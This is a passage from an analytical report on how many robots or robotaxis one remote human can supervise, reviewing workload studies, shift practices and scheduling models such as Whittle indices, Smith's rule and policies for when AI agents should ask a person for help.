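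The inputs to the formulas are hard to measure. Most of the effort of helping a robot is mental, and Olsen and Goodrich note that an observer can't tell whether a user is concentrating on the robot or daydreaming. Users also step in before a robot gets stuck if they see it heading for a dead end or don't trust it, so neglect time depends partly on the user. Interaction takes more effort as the number of robots grows, because the person has to remember what each one was doing, so a fan-out calculated from one robot is probably too high for ten.

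*Plan or not* (2014) estimates fan-out, the number of robots one person can supervise, from the attention that a single robot takes up. Participants worked with a remote robot on a search-and-rescue task and solved puzzles in the time left over. The estimated fan-out was 1.66 for an ordinary robot and 2.30 for one that could plan its own actions, which means that the robot took up 60% of a person's time without planning and 43% with it. That is a real improvement, but it doesn't show that anyone could manage two of these robots, since a second robot would add time spent switching between them.

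### Four drones and the cost of not noticing

Cummings and Mitchell drew their evidence from a military simulation in which each operator supervised four drones attacking air defences. The drones flew routes the software had planned in advance. The operator watched for new threats, changed routes and gave the commands to arm and fire.

Counting the waits lowered the predicted capacity by up to 67%, and the largest share of the delay came from operators losing track of the situation. Capacity was still 36% lower in a highly automated version, where operators dealt only with exceptions and little queueing was expected. If the predicted fan-out were ten, these reductions would leave about three vehicles and about six, respectively. The simulation always had four drones, so results for any other number are extrapolations.

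The skill the operators lost is called situation awareness. *FleetScape* (2026), which presents a mixed-reality display for supervising drone fleets, describes three levels of it: perceiving what is relevant, understanding what it means and anticipating what will happen next. According to the paper, part of the difficulty comes from interfaces that split the information between camera feeds, maps and data panels, because the operator has to reassemble the picture after every switch. Operators also have to mentally rotate the view to match the direction a drone is facing.

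When a robotaxi sends a request, software assigns it to an operator, who does not have to notice the car first. This removes much of the delay that dominated the drone experiment. The delay remains when a car has a problem it does not detect. Cummings and Mitchell say an operator may take anywhere from seconds to minutes to recognise such a problem.

Even when a car signals that it needs help, the supervisor has to understand an unfamiliar street. If that takes ten seconds and answering takes another 30, the cap in the invented fleet falls from 120 vehicles per supervisor to 90.

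Pooling may add to this reading time. If the same car requests help again at the next obstacle, a different agent may answer and have to learn the situation from the beginning. Queueing formulas include the benefit of sharing staff but not this added time.

*Direct and Indirect Communication in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction* (2021) lists related problems in teams of operators, including uneven workloads and uneven awareness of what is going on. Operators who lose track of the task, the state of the system or their colleagues are said to be "out of the loop", and they perform worse.

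### One to four cars at a roadworks

Colley, Westhauser and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing ROADS*, tested a task closer to robotaxi work. They asked 23 people aged 18 to 28, none with experience of remote control, to guide simulated cars through roadworks on a three-lane road. Between one and four cars requested help at once, and the participant had 120 seconds to get them all through. The participant planned each car's path while the car controlled its speed and avoided collisions, so the task was remote assistance.

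| Cars requesting help at once | Time available per car | Workload (20-point scale) | Average distance from lane centre (one car = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 seconds | 5.5 | 100 |
| 2 | 60 seconds | 7.8 | 117 |
| 3 | 40 seconds | 8.9 | 134 |
| 4 | 30 seconds | 9.5 | 125 |

Participants also missed more requests and left cars waiting longer as the number of cars rose. Colley and colleagues conclude that one person can handle several requests at once, but less well. Their software could have presented seven cars, but they stopped at four because pilot tests showed that four were already very demanding.

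Participants had 120 seconds regardless of the number of cars, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of divided attention from the effect of having less time per car. Someone who handled four cars one after another would also have had only 30 seconds for each. For a company, the result is most relevant to surges, when agents have many cars to handle and too little time. On an ordinary day, Waymo assigns requests to agents who are free, so they do not have to handle several cars at once.

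Workload averaged 9.7 when participants drew a path with the mouse, 8.0 when they placed points for the car to follow, and 6.1 when they chose from paths that the software proposed. The difference between drawing and choosing was nearly as large as the difference between supervising four cars and supervising one.

The number of inputs probably explains much of this. Unless the participant zoomed out, each car needed at least ten drawn paths, seven points or three choices, depending on the method. With four cars, participants had to draw at least one path every three seconds for two minutes, or make at least one choice every ten seconds. They missed the most requests when drawing paths for four cars.

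Motional's cars already send a proposed plan with each request, which is close to the method that worked best. The method depends on the software finding a good path and lacking only permission or confidence to take it. If the software cannot find one, a person has to draw the path, and the request will take much longer than average.

Eye tracking showed that participants looked mostly at the main view of the car they were guiding. When there were several requests, they spent over a quarter of their attention on a side panel showing another car. They hardly looked at the list of requests. One participant wanted the display to switch automatically to the most urgent car.

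Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Fleet-DAgger*, describe the same difficulty in large robot fleets, where just identifying which robot to help can overwhelm a person. One remedy they list is a software adviser that filters the robots' requests before a person sees them. This can save the person from searching, but the person won't hear about the machines whose requests are filtered out.

### Too busy and not busy enough

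Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. The queueing formulas have no such limit, and they give large fleets high ratios because large teams can stay busy with little waiting. The next table applies a 70% limit to the invented fleets, in which each vehicle sends one request per hour and each request takes 30 seconds to handle.

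| Vehicles in service | Supervisors by queueing formula | Vehicles per supervisor | Supervisors with 70% limit | Vehicles per supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 5 | 60 | 5 | 60 |
| 3,000 | 30 | 100 | 36 | 83 |
| 30,000 | 266 | 113 | 358 | 84 |

The small fleet needs no more people, since its supervisors are busy only half the time. The largest fleet needs 35% more, which leaves it with hardly more vehicles per person than a fleet a tenth of its size. If the limit holds for remote assistants, a company with thousands of vehicles can raise that ratio only by reducing the number of requests or handling them faster. The extra staff would also protect the company if its forecast were too low.

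It is uncertain whether the limit holds for remote assistants, because they answer short, separate questions, while the drone operators in these studies had continuing missions to plan. Agents at the large call centre that Gans and colleagues describe were busy about 80% of the time at the peak of the day. But an agent who is slightly slower at the end of a busy hour only annoys a customer, while a remote assistant who misreads a scene can send a car past a school bus, as happened in Austin.

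*Mixed Human-Robot Team Surveillance* (2013) offers a way to build such a limit into the schedule. In this mathematical model, the system suggests a rest whenever a person's recent workload rises above a threshold. The length of the rest is

rest = τ × ln(recent workload / best workload)

Here τ measures how slowly the effect of recent work wears off. If an operator has been busy 90% of the time, works best at 70% and has a τ of ten minutes (all invented figures), the system suggests a break of two and a half minutes. In queueing formulas, this break would be wasted time whenever a request is waiting. The paper does not test the rule on people, and before using it a company would have to measure τ and the best workload for its own staff.

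The model also predicts slow responses when operators have almost nothing to do. Cummings and Mitchell likewise attribute some loss of awareness to boredom and complacency. This could be a problem for small fleets. WeRide's Saudi service reportedly had one operator for every three cars. If each car made one 30-second request per hour, that operator would have 90 seconds of work per hour. Giving the same person 20 more cars might well improve their answers and lower costs.

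Touch alerts may help during quiet periods. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026), participants watched automated ground and aerial vehicles for rare hazards. Touch cues, with or without visual ones, gave better awareness scores than visual cues alone and did not increase workload. That fits the eye-tracking results from the roadworks experiment, in which the main view left little attention for anything else on the screen. However, participants rated their own awareness in a questionnaire, and someone who missed a hazard may not know it. Counts of missed hazards and reaction times would be better evidence for a company choosing an alert.

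### Remote driving and delay

Research on latency mostly concerns remote driving. Colley and colleagues summarise work by Missy Cummings, co-author of the drone study, and others. These researchers consider it unsafe to ask a remote person to take over a fast-moving vehicle within seconds, because the signal takes time to travel and the person then needs time to get oriented and react. They consider takeovers acceptable only when the vehicle is moving at less than 10 mph or has already pulled onto the shoulder. Tesla's speed limits for remote driving are consistent with that advice, although its crashes show that remote drivers can still make mistakes at low speed.

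Another study that Colley and colleagues describe tested video over the kinds of wireless network vehicles use and found a trade-off between sharpness and delay. A remote driver needs recent images, even if they are a little coarse. A remote assistant deciding whether a bag is empty or a bus is loading children is probably better off with a sharp image that is half a second older. A company with both kinds of staff may therefore need different video settings for each.

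Olsen and Goodrich connected latency with neglect. A robot waiting for a delayed signal is in much the same position as one whose user is looking elsewhere, so designs that tolerate delay also tolerate neglect. Waymo's choice to have remote agents advise its cars rather than drive them fits this reasoning, because a car that can keep driving safely during a slow connection can also keep driving while every agent is busy. The roadworks experiment did not include latency, so it cannot show how much delay an assistant can tolerate.

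Remote driving also takes attention away from the rest of the fleet, so a supervisor of ten vehicles who takes over one leaves nine unwatched. Colley and colleagues cite researchers who ask how many extra operators a team needs at that moment, up to one for each remaining vehicle. They also describe a proposal to divide the work among people who drive single vehicles, people who manage a fleet and a coordinator who keeps an overview of every incident. This lets fleet managers keep watching the other vehicles during a long drive, but it splits the staff into smaller groups, which are less efficient according to the queueing calculations.

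### What experienced operators said

Tener and Lanir (2025), in *Guiding, not Driving*, showed 14 people a design for a remote-assistance interface. Twelve had extensive experience operating ground vehicles remotely, mostly army vehicles and shuttles, and the other two had worked on developing such systems. Over a video call, the participants clicked through a 175-screen prototype and talked about what they were doing. The scenarios were a police roadblock, a busy junction and an obstacle in the road. The operator chose commands such as "Bypass from Left", which the vehicle was meant to carry out.

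All but one participant thought such commands were realistic and desirable. Several added that it depends on the situation, and one estimated that commands would be enough in seven cases out of ten, with manual driving needed for the rest. That is one person's guess, but the share of cases that need manual driving could have a large effect on staffing. If a command takes 30 seconds and a remote drive takes five minutes (invented durations), the average request takes 1.85 minutes, and remote driving takes up four-fifths of the supervisor's time on requests. The cap in the invented fleet would fall from 120 vehicles per supervisor to 32. A company that wants a high ratio has to handle those three cases in ten another way, such as by sending a roadside crew.

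The participants' main concern was the lack of context, because an operator joins a situation without having seen how the vehicle got there. One participant liked the display of recent traffic signs because "you are landing from nowhere". Six people wanted a full view around the vehicle, particularly to the rear, and five wanted to explore the map. Some suggested commands were also of little use. Four participants were reluctant to use the U-turn command at the busy junction because it would not get the vehicle into the traffic it had to join. Operators lose time on poor suggestions because they have to reject them before looking for a better option.

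One participant was used to seeing the whole fleet before connecting to a single vehicle and wanted the same here. Handing each agent one request at a time, as some robotaxi companies do, gives the agent less to look at and prevents picking the easy cases. But an agent who sees only one dark traffic light at a time can't tell that a district has lost power. The alert Waymo added after the San Francisco blackout provides part of that wider view.

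The HAVOC project, which Colley and colleagues summarise, is a rare example of one person watching many road vehicles. Fifteen participants each monitored ten automated trucks and had to help in five events, two of which required driving with a steering wheel and pedals. They complained that they lacked the information to control a truck properly and were unsure when it could take over again, and they wanted a view all the way around it. Experienced operators made similar complaints to Tener and Lanir, which suggests that the problem lies in what the screen shows rather than in the participants' lack of practice.

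### Shifts, breaks and pressure

Laboratory sessions are much shorter than working days. The roadworks experiment lasted about 80 minutes per person, including the introduction and questionnaires, compared with a 12-hour shift at Aurora. Aurora told Senator Markey that its specialists must leave their workstations completely during breaks, receive training on fatigue and can take time off for it without punishment.

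In their answers to Markey, the other companies described different ways of dealing with tiredness. Tesla's operators work up to five days in a row, with about seven and a half hours at the screen each day, a half-hour lunch and two 15-minute breaks. They average almost two hours between breaks, compared with 75 minutes at May Mobility. Tesla also uses software to detect inattention, while May Mobility asks its agents before every shift whether they are rested and has a manager assess them. Waymo's agents can log out whenever they feel tired, and the system passes their work to others. That rule is sensible on a normal day, but on a night like the blackout, each agent who logs out leaves a longer queue for the rest.

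Waymo removes an agent's certification immediately after a mistake and restores it only after further training. This should keep careless people away from live vehicles. It could also leave fewer staff available during a surge, when mistakes may be most frequent. Waymo did not say whether it suspends the rule at such times.

Several companies forbid phones in the workspace, and Aurora also limits irrelevant conversation. Such rules suit a busy room but may do less for someone on a quiet night shift, who has to stay alert when nothing is happening. None of the companies told Markey how often staff make mistakes, or how long they take to answer, at different hours of a shift. Those figures would show whether a 12-hour shift or a two-hour stretch at the screen is too long. The companies should be able to compile them, since they log every remote session.

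### From novices in a simulator to professional staff

The participants in the roadworks experiment differed from professional staff in ways that would affect the results in opposite directions. They had practised for only part of one session, so trained agents would probably miss fewer requests. But the participants were also young, keen on automated vehicles and used to computer games, playing an average of 13 hours a week. They worked briefly on one kind of problem, with a clear view from above, no signal delay and no risk of hurting anyone, advantages that an agent in the tenth hour of a shift would not have.

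Comparisons between conditions are therefore more reliable than absolute numbers. Each participant tried every method, so the finding that choosing a path is easier than drawing one doesn't depend on how skilled the participants were. Participants found four simultaneous cars very demanding, but more skilled professionals might not reach the same level of strain until five or six. Tener and Lanir's participants had the relevant skill but clicked through a prototype without time pressure, so their comments are a better guide to what a screen should show than to how many vehicles a person could serve.

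These results do not rule out a ratio of 40 vehicles in service per person for staff who only answer requests. If each vehicle sent about two requests an hour and each request took 30 seconds, that person would be busy 70% of the time. At the rate the press reported for Cruise, four to eight requests an hour, the same 70% limit would allow only 10 to 21 vehicles. The studies of people make the request rate more important, because people may start to make mistakes well before the queue becomes unmanageable.

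The evidence is much less favourable for staff who have to watch vehicles and notice problems themselves. Cummings and Mitchell's review of earlier simulations found that one person could control up to 12 drones or eight ground vehicles, and the truck study went up to ten. WeRide has not made clear whether its remote staff in China watch their 40 cars continuously. If they do, each of them has more than three times as many vehicles as the operators in any of these experiments.

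## Mathematical models of which robot to help first

The queueing formulas assume that staff answer requests in order of arrival. Answering them in a different order can reduce delay without adding staff, and researchers in robotics and operations research have proposed several models for choosing that order. The models differ mainly in what the planner has to know in advance. Nearly all the evidence for them comes from simulations, in which the planner usually has perfectly accurate information.

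### The allocation problem

N robots share M supervisors, and M is smaller than N. Time passes in short steps. At each step, robot i is in some state xᵢ, such as driving towards its third waypoint or standing there with a fault. A planner, which may be a person or a program, sets aᵢ to 1 for each robot that gets help in that step and to 0 for the others. Each supervisor can help only one robot at a time, so

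a₁ + a₂ + … + a_N ≤ M

Each robot then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on its present state and on whether it got help. A robot without help changes too, because it may drive on, break down or free itself. Each step also has a cost cᵢ for each robot, which covers delay, failure and the supervisor's time. The planner wants the rule with the lowest expected total cost:

E [ Σₜ γᵗ × (c₁ + c₂ + … + c_N) ]

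The discount factor γ is slightly below 1, so later costs count a little less.

For a very small fleet, a computer can work out exactly which robot to help first by going through every combination of the robots' states. If each robot has 15 possible states, four robots have about 50,000 combinations and ten have 577 billion. Researchers therefore look for simpler rules that come close to the best one.

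### Three robots and one supervisor

Two simple rules are to help the robot that asked first or the one whose need is most urgent, but either rule can pick the wrong robot. In this invented example, three delivery robots have stopped, and each costs something for every minute it stands still.

| Robot | Order of request | Cost per minute | Time needed to help |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, parked at a kerb | First | 1 | 5 minutes |
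| B, blocking a road | Second | 4 | 10 minutes |
| C, blocking a shop door | Third | 2 | 1 minute |

Helping the robots in order of arrival frees A after 5 minutes, B after 15 and C after 16, for a total cost of 5 × 1 + 15 × 4 + 16 × 2 = 97. Starting with the most urgent robot (B, C, A) lowers the cost to 78. The best order is C, B, A, with a cost of 62. Helping C before B delays B by one minute, which adds 4, but frees the shop door ten minutes sooner, which saves 20.

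The best order ranks the robots by cost per minute divided by the time needed to help them, highest first. The results are 2 for C, 0.4 for B and 0.2 for A. This is Smith's rule, from a 1956 paper on scheduling. It depends on handling times being known and on the robots' situations not changing while they wait. Suppose B is stuck behind a van that will drive off after six minutes. The supervisor should then help C and A and leave B alone, although B is the most urgent of the three, which lowers the total cost to 32.

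### An index for each robot

Dahiya, Akbarzadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Operator Allocation for Multi-Robot Assistance*, model robots whose condition changes whether or not anyone helps them. Delivery robots cross a city through a series of waypoints. At each step, a robot may reach its next waypoint, stay where it is or stop with a fault. A faulted robot stays stopped until an operator helps it. Operators can also take over a robot that is still moving to get it past a difficult spot before it fails.

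Mathematicians call this kind of problem a restless multi-armed bandit, after the slot machine. A gambler can play only a few of many machines at a time, and the machines are restless because they change even when nobody plays them. Peter Whittle proposed a way to handle such problems in 1988. Dahiya and colleagues apply it in three steps:

1. Consider one robot on its own, and imagine that it can have a supervisor at any time for a fixed charge per step.
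2. For each state the robot can be in, find the charge at which helping it is just worthwhile. This is the state's Whittle index.
3. At every step, look up the index of each robot's current state and send the M supervisors to the M highest indices, ignoring any that are not positive.

The next table gives the indices for a robot with invented probabilities that fall within the ranges Dahiya and colleagues used. Without help, a moving robot has a 40% chance of reaching its next waypoint in a step and a 30% chance of a fault. With help, a moving or stopped robot has an 80% chance of reaching the next waypoint. The costs come from the paper's simulations, at 2 per step for a moving robot, 4 for a stopped one and 0.75 extra for help, with a discount factor of 0.99.

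| State of the robot | Whittle index |
|---|---|
| Stopped, one waypoint to go | 316 |
| Stopped, two waypoints to go | 220 |
| Moving, one waypoint to go | 2.7 |

The stopped robots have high indices because a robot that never gets help incurs a penalty of 4 per step forever, totaling 400 after discounting. A single supervisor would go to the stopped robot closer to its goal, since the other will probably need help again later. A third supervisor would help the moving robot, because its index is still above zero.

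The method works only if raising the charge never makes help more attractive. Otherwise, a state might be worth helping at a charge of 5, not at 10 and again at 15, so it would have no single index. Dahiya and colleagues call this property indexability and derive a test for it that a computer can run separately for each waypoint of each robot. A robot always passes if the operator helps by driving it past the obstacle. If the operator can only reset the robot where it stands, the robot passes when faults are not too frequent and resets succeed often enough. In one of their examples, a 15% chance of success per step was enough.

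The test is stricter than necessary. Of 1,000 random cases with a discount factor of 0.99, 940 had valid indices, but the test confirmed only 452. Even valid indices don't guarantee the best decisions, because they come from an easier problem in which the number of busy supervisors only has to equal M on average.

In simulations with up to four robots and two operators, Dahiya and colleagues could compare the index rule with the true optimum. The rule performed within 13% of the optimum and did worst when there were many robots per operator. In simulations with up to 25 robots, it beat a rule that ranked robots by the immediate benefit of help, rules that looked one or two steps ahead, and, by the widest margin, a rule that picked stopped robots at random. For nine robots and three operators, the index rule took about two millionths of a second per decision, while looking two steps ahead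 took about a minute. A company can also add a robot without recalculating the indices of the others.

The planner needs each robot's chances of success and failure at every waypoint, with and without help. Dahiya and colleagues suggest estimating these from past records, but they did not test the rule with wrong estimates. In the example, if the stopped robot with one waypoint to go actually had a 20% chance per step of getting past the obstacle alone, its index would be 11 instead of 316, and the supervisor should go to the other stopped robot first. Waymo's cars resolve most of their requests alone, so assuming that a stopped car stays stopped would badly distort their priorities.

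The model also assumes that each robot's state changes independently of the others, so helping one never frees another. This assumption failed in the San Francisco blackout, when robotaxis blocked one another. Ranking the cars by index would also have meant ordering hundreds of requests that one message could have resolved.

The model also assumes that supervisors can switch robots at every step without penalty, but people need time to understand each new scene. Hoque and colleagues address this by setting a minimum time that a supervisor must stay with a robot. They also replace the calculated index with scores that robots learn from experience.

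### When all the task times are known

*Scheduling Operator Assistance for Shared Autonomy in Multi-Robot Teams* (Cai, Dahiya and colleagues, 2022) models the problem without chance. Each robot has a fixed list of tasks, all of which it can do alone. An operator who drives the robot remotely finishes the task at least as fast, but can help only one robot at a time and can't join a task that is already under way. The time each task takes with and without help is known in advance, and the goal is to minimise the makespan, the time until the last robot finishes.

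In an invented example, two robots have two tasks each.

| Task | Alone | With the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Robot A, first task | 10 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Robot A, second task | 12 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Robot B, first task | 14 minutes | 14 minutes |
| Robot B, second task | 12 minutes | 6 minutes |

Without help, A finishes at minute 22 and B at minute 26. Cai and colleagues' method starts with the robot that finishes last and helps it with the task where help saves the most time. Helping B with its second task lets it finish at minute 20, so A is now last. Help saves A the most time on its second task, which the operator can work on from minute 10 to minute 16. But B is ready for help at minute 14 and has to wait until the operator is free, so it finishes at minute 22 and the makespan is still 22 minutes.

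More help for B would not fix this. The next step is to look for times when the operator is idle, which here is the first ten minutes, spent waiting for A. If the operator also helps A with its first task, A finishes all its work after 12 minutes, B gets help as soon as it is ready, and the last robot finishes after 20 minutes. The operator has to start with A, even though B is the robot delaying the team.

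Cai and colleagues prove that finding the best schedule is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. Their proof translates a logic puzzle known to be hard into a set of robot missions. Each clause of the puzzle becomes a robot that needs help at least once to finish in time. Tasks representing a statement and its opposite overlap, so the operator can't help with both. A fast enough schedule exists only if the puzzle has a solution.

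An exact solver took about five minutes for three robots with 15 tasks each, while the approximate method took about five seconds for four robots with 40 tasks each. In tests small enough to solve exactly, with up to four robots and 11 tasks each, the approximate method's time for all robots to finish was within 5% of the shortest possible in over 90% of cases. Without any help, the robots took 21% longer than the optimum on average. The method also beat a simple rule of always sending the operator to the slowest robot's next task, by 6% to 10% in small and medium cases.

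The advantage shrank as the team grew, because one operator makes little difference to a large team whose robots can all finish alone. This result does not apply to a robotaxi that stops until somebody answers.

An order calculated in advance can work badly if the task times are wrong. If A's second task took the operator 14 minutes instead of 6, B would wait until minute 20 and finish at minute 26, as late as it would with no help. Cai and colleagues leave imperfect information, and schedules that adapt to new observations, for future research. *Online Scheduling of Operator Assistance for Multi-Robot Teams*, a later study from the University of Waterloo, considers random task times as well as known ones.

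The choice of objective matters as much as the method. Dahiya and colleagues add up the costs of all robots, which in the earlier example puts the robot closest to its goal first. A planner who minimises the makespan, the time until the last robot finishes, has no reason to hurry a robot that will finish early anyway, except to free the operator. Adding up costs better suits a taxi company, whose passengers each care about their own delay, while minimising the makespan better suits a warehouse that can't dispatch a lorry until the last robot has delivered its load.

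### A supervisor who has to travel

Unlike a remote operator, a roadside crew takes more or less time to reach each robot depending on the order of its visits. Suppose a supervisor is between three stranded robots, one 5 minutes to the east and the others 6 and 7 minutes to the west. Ignoring repair time, if the supervisor goes to the closest robot first, the three wait 5, 16 and 17 minutes, or 38 in total. If the supervisor goes west first, they wait 6, 7 and 19 minutes, or 32 in total.

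*Traversing Supervisor Problem* (Ji, Dong and Driggs-Campbell, 2022) studies which robot to help first when small farm robots drive between rows of crops to measure plants. A robot blocked by a fallen plant needs somebody to come and move the plant, so remote help is useless. The planner represents the supervisor, the robots and a control centre as points on a map. Each stranded robot has a reward, the extra distance it can expect to travel if the supervisor rescues it. Each route between two points has a travel time.

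The planner then looks for the route whose rewards most exceed its travel cost, which may mean leaving out a robot that isn't worth the trip. Rewards and distances change as the other robots move, and Ji and colleagues knew of no exact method for this changing problem other than trying every route. Instead, at each step, their planner calculates the best route as if rewards and distances were fixed, and sends the supervisor towards the first robot on it. It also adds a penalty that encourages visiting robots that have fallen behind before those that are well ahead.

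They tested this on a simulated farm with five weed patterns, running each pattern ten times. The table shows how many time steps six robots needed to cover the whole field, depending on how reliable the robots were.

| Rule for choosing the next robot | Low reliability | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest reward after travel cost | 1,190 | 1,036 | 760 |
| Furthest from its destination | 1,010 | 869 | 666 |
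| Closest to the supervisor | 929 | 826 | 662 |
| Gittins index (reward discounted for travel time) | 967 | 818 | 660 |
| Planned route | 906 | 788 | 626 |

The planned route was always fastest, but it beat the closest-robot rule by only about 3% to 5%. With four robots instead of six, the gap was under 2%, and the supervisor spent slightly more time away from the control centre. The planned route also left robots waiting longer for help than the closest-robot rule or the Gittins index did, and was behind both for the first half of the work. It overtook them later because it had kept the robots' progress more even. That suits a farm, where the job is done when the whole field is covered, but a company with passengers in its stranded cars would probably not accept longer waits to finish the shift earlier.

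The planner needs to know how likely a robot is to fail at each place on the farm, which Ji and colleagues suggest estimating from aerial surveys of weeds and terrain. Their simulation gave the planner the true probabilities, and they report no test with wrong ones. The closest-robot rule doesn't use these estimates, so its small disadvantage could easily disappear if they were poor. For a robotaxi company, travel times would be just as uncertain on a night like the San Francisco blackout.

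### When the supervisor's skill is unknown

These three models treat supervisors as interchangeable or assume that help works as expected. Costen, Gautier and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Robot Allocation of Assistance from a Shared Uncertain Operator*, assume that the system cannot observe the operator's attention and skill directly and has to learn about them. Robots bid for the operator's help, and each bid reflects both the benefit of getting help now and the value of what the system would learn about the operator.

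An invented example shows why learning about an operator's skill can change the decision. A new operator is equally likely to be skilled, solving 90% of hard cases, or inexperienced, solving 50%. Helping robot A, whose problem anyone can solve, would save 10 minutes. Solving robot B's hard problem would save 12 minutes, but the operator has a 70% chance of success, so helping B would save 8.4 minutes on average. A would therefore win if the bids counted only the immediate benefit.

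Now suppose that four more hard cases will follow. In each, help saves 20 minutes if the operator succeeds, while a detour saves 13 for certain. Without more information, the planner would choose the operator each time, for an expected saving of 14 minutes. If the operator works on B's problem first and fails, the chance of success on the next hard case falls to 57%, and the planner chooses the detour. If the operator succeeds, the chance rises to 76%, and the planner chooses the operator. Averaged over both outcomes, the expected saving is 14.5 minutes per case instead of 14. This extra half minute on each of the four cases raises B's bid to 10.4, and B wins.

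Costen and colleagues' approach did better on two test problems than methods that ignore the operator's hidden qualities, and the whole system did better when the robots' bids included the value of information. *Shared Autonomy Systems with Stochastic Operator Models* (Costen, Rigter and colleagues, 2022) presents an earlier model of a single shared-autonomy system, which also outperformed traditional models in a simulated task and a computer game.

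This approach needs less advance knowledge of the operator than the others, but it still needs a model of how skill affects results. In the example, a skilled operator who failed on B by bad luck would lose four cases they would probably have solved. The system's morning estimate of an operator's skill may also be wrong by evening if their attention fades during the shift. Some requests, such as those about a school bus, should not be used to test an operator's skill because a mistake could be dangerous. Waymo uses similar information more crudely when it suspends an agent's certification after a mistake.

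### Machines that can answer their own questions

By the time a person is free to answer a request, the answer may no longer be needed. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) includes this possibility in a model of one person overseeing several AI agents, which are programs that carry out jobs such as purchases or coding. Each agent lacks one piece of information, such as the latest acceptable delivery date for a purchase.

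In each period, an agent can search existing records for the missing information, do work that does not depend on it, or send the person a question. The person is available in only some periods and answers at most one question in each. An agent can keep working or searching after it has asked, and it withdraws the question if it finds the answer first. The model assigns a penalty to each search, question sent and answer, and to each period of delay, with higher delay penalties for urgent jobs. A central planner, which knows these penalties and the relevant probabilities, chooses every agent's actions.

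The information may not be in the records at all, so each failed search makes another one less promising. If p is the probability that the records contain the answer and α is the chance that one search finds it there, the next search after k failures succeeds with probability

q(k) = p α (1 − α)ᵏ / (1 − p + p (1 − α)ᵏ)

With p = 0.6 and α = 0.5, the chance of success is 30% for the first search, 21% for the second and 14% for the third. Wang and colleagues prove that an agent with nothing else to do should search until a certain number of attempts have failed and then ask. In their example, if the penalty for interrupting the person is low, the agent should ask at once and keep searching while it waits, giving up after five failures. If the penalty is very high, it should search six times before asking.

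An agent with other work to do may be right to ask sooner. It loses little by waiting because it can work until the person answers, whereas searching for the answer itself would interrupt that work. In one example, adding a single period of other work raised the probability that the person had to answer from 50% to 75%. Letting agents withdraw questions can have the same effect, because asking no longer means giving up their own search. In the same example, that option lowered the total cost from 3.60 to 3.55 but also raised the probability that the person had to answer from 50% to 75%.

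A car that sees an obstacle 200 metres ahead can drive on while a person reads its question, much as an agent with other work can keep working while it waits. A car that has already stopped gains more from taking another look before asking. Waymo's low threshold for requests makes sense on this reasoning, and Wang and colleagues warn against judging agents by how rarely they ask. The comparison is limited because a question that an agent withdraws in this model takes none of the person's answering time, unlike a request that a remote assistant has already opened.

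### Why the other questions in the queue matter

Wang and colleagues also prove that, in their model, no score calculated from each job alone always picks the right question to answer first. Their example has three jobs and a person who is always available. Job A is urgent, with a delay cost of 4 per period, but a search has a 75% chance of settling it. Job B has a delay cost of 1, and a search has a 10% chance of settling it. Job C has a delay cost of 0.5, and only the person can settle it.

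| Jobs waiting | Total cost if the person answers A first | Total cost if the person answers B first |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6.100 | 6.135 |
| A, B and C | 7.650 | 7.360 |

With only A and B waiting, the person should help A first because its question is more urgent. When C joins them, the person should start with B, although nothing about A or B has changed. A will probably settle its own question by searching while the person helps B, and the person can then turn to C. If the person starts with A instead, both B and C will probably still need answers afterwards.

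This result explains how ranking machines by urgency can go wrong when some are likely to solve their own problems. It does not show that the Whittle index, which is also a score calculated from each robot alone, performs badly for robots, whose situation differs from that of the agents. Wang and colleagues found that approximate scores of this kind can still be useful.

An alternative, the Pairwise Coordination Policy, first calculates the lowest possible cost of each job if it had a person to itself, then the lowest cost of each pair of jobs if they shared one person. The difference between a pair's cost and the sum of its two single costs measures how much the jobs delay each other. The planner estimates the future cost of the whole set by adding all the single costs and all the pair differences. At each step, it chooses the action with the lowest immediate cost plus estimated future cost,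 then recalculates.

If neither job can be settled by searching and no other work is left, one question has to wait for the other. The resulting loss is the smaller of the two penalties per period of delay, multiplied by the expected wait for the person. If the penalties are 4 and 1 and the person is available half the time, the second question waits two extra periods on average, so the loss is 2.

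In that situation, answering questions in descending order of delay cost is optimal for any number of jobs. This is Smith's rule again, with equal answer times. Sorting by urgency is therefore right when the machines can't solve their problems on their own, they have nothing useful to do while they wait, and all answers take equally long. Many of the cars waiting at dark signals in San Francisco came close to meeting these conditions, but an ordinary mix of requests does not.

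### How the pairwise policy performed

Wang and colleagues compared the pairwise policy with the optimum in 864 simulated sets of three or four jobs. Its cost was 0.07% above the optimum on average and 1.87% above it in the worst case. Its cost was also 18% lower than that of always asking about the most urgent job first, and 29% lower than that of searching once and then asking. The fairest comparison is with a policy that plans each job carefully but ignores the others, and the pairwise policy's cost was only 1.1% lower than that on average. In a separate set of simulations, this difference grew from 2.3% with four jobs to 12.1% with 48. Coordination may therefore matter more for someone who serves 40 machines than for someone who serves four.

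They also ran a trial in which agents built on the gpt-6.1-sol language model handled purchases, while a script played the person. When searches were expensive and the person was available only a quarter of the time, the pairwise policy saved 11% compared with the policy that ignores other jobs, though the result varied widely across the ten sets of jobs. When searches were expensive but the person was always available, the two policies cost exactly the same. The agents made no mistakes, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the design of the documents, so the trial tested the order of questions and not the agents' judgment.

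Only their paper reports what happens when the planner has wrong numbers. In 144 simulated sets of four jobs, the pairwise policy cost 0.10% more than the optimum with correct inputs. Wrong estimates of the chance that a search succeeds, or of how often the person is available, raised the average excess to at most 0.74%. The worst case rose from 1.76% to 10.26%. When the planner thought the person was less available than they were, the policy that ignores other jobs beat the pairwise one. A company that plans for a busy shift and then has a quiet one would make this mistake, though it would also have spare staff.

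Two other assumptions would matter more for vehicles. The first is that the person is available at random in each period, whereas real people tend to be busy or free for long stretches. Wang and colleagues expect that, in that case, questions should be ready when a free stretch begins. The second is that every search result and answer is correct, so the model cannot show when a slower but safer answer, such as a second opinion about a school bus, is worth a longer queue.

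## Experiments that rank robots by predicted need for help

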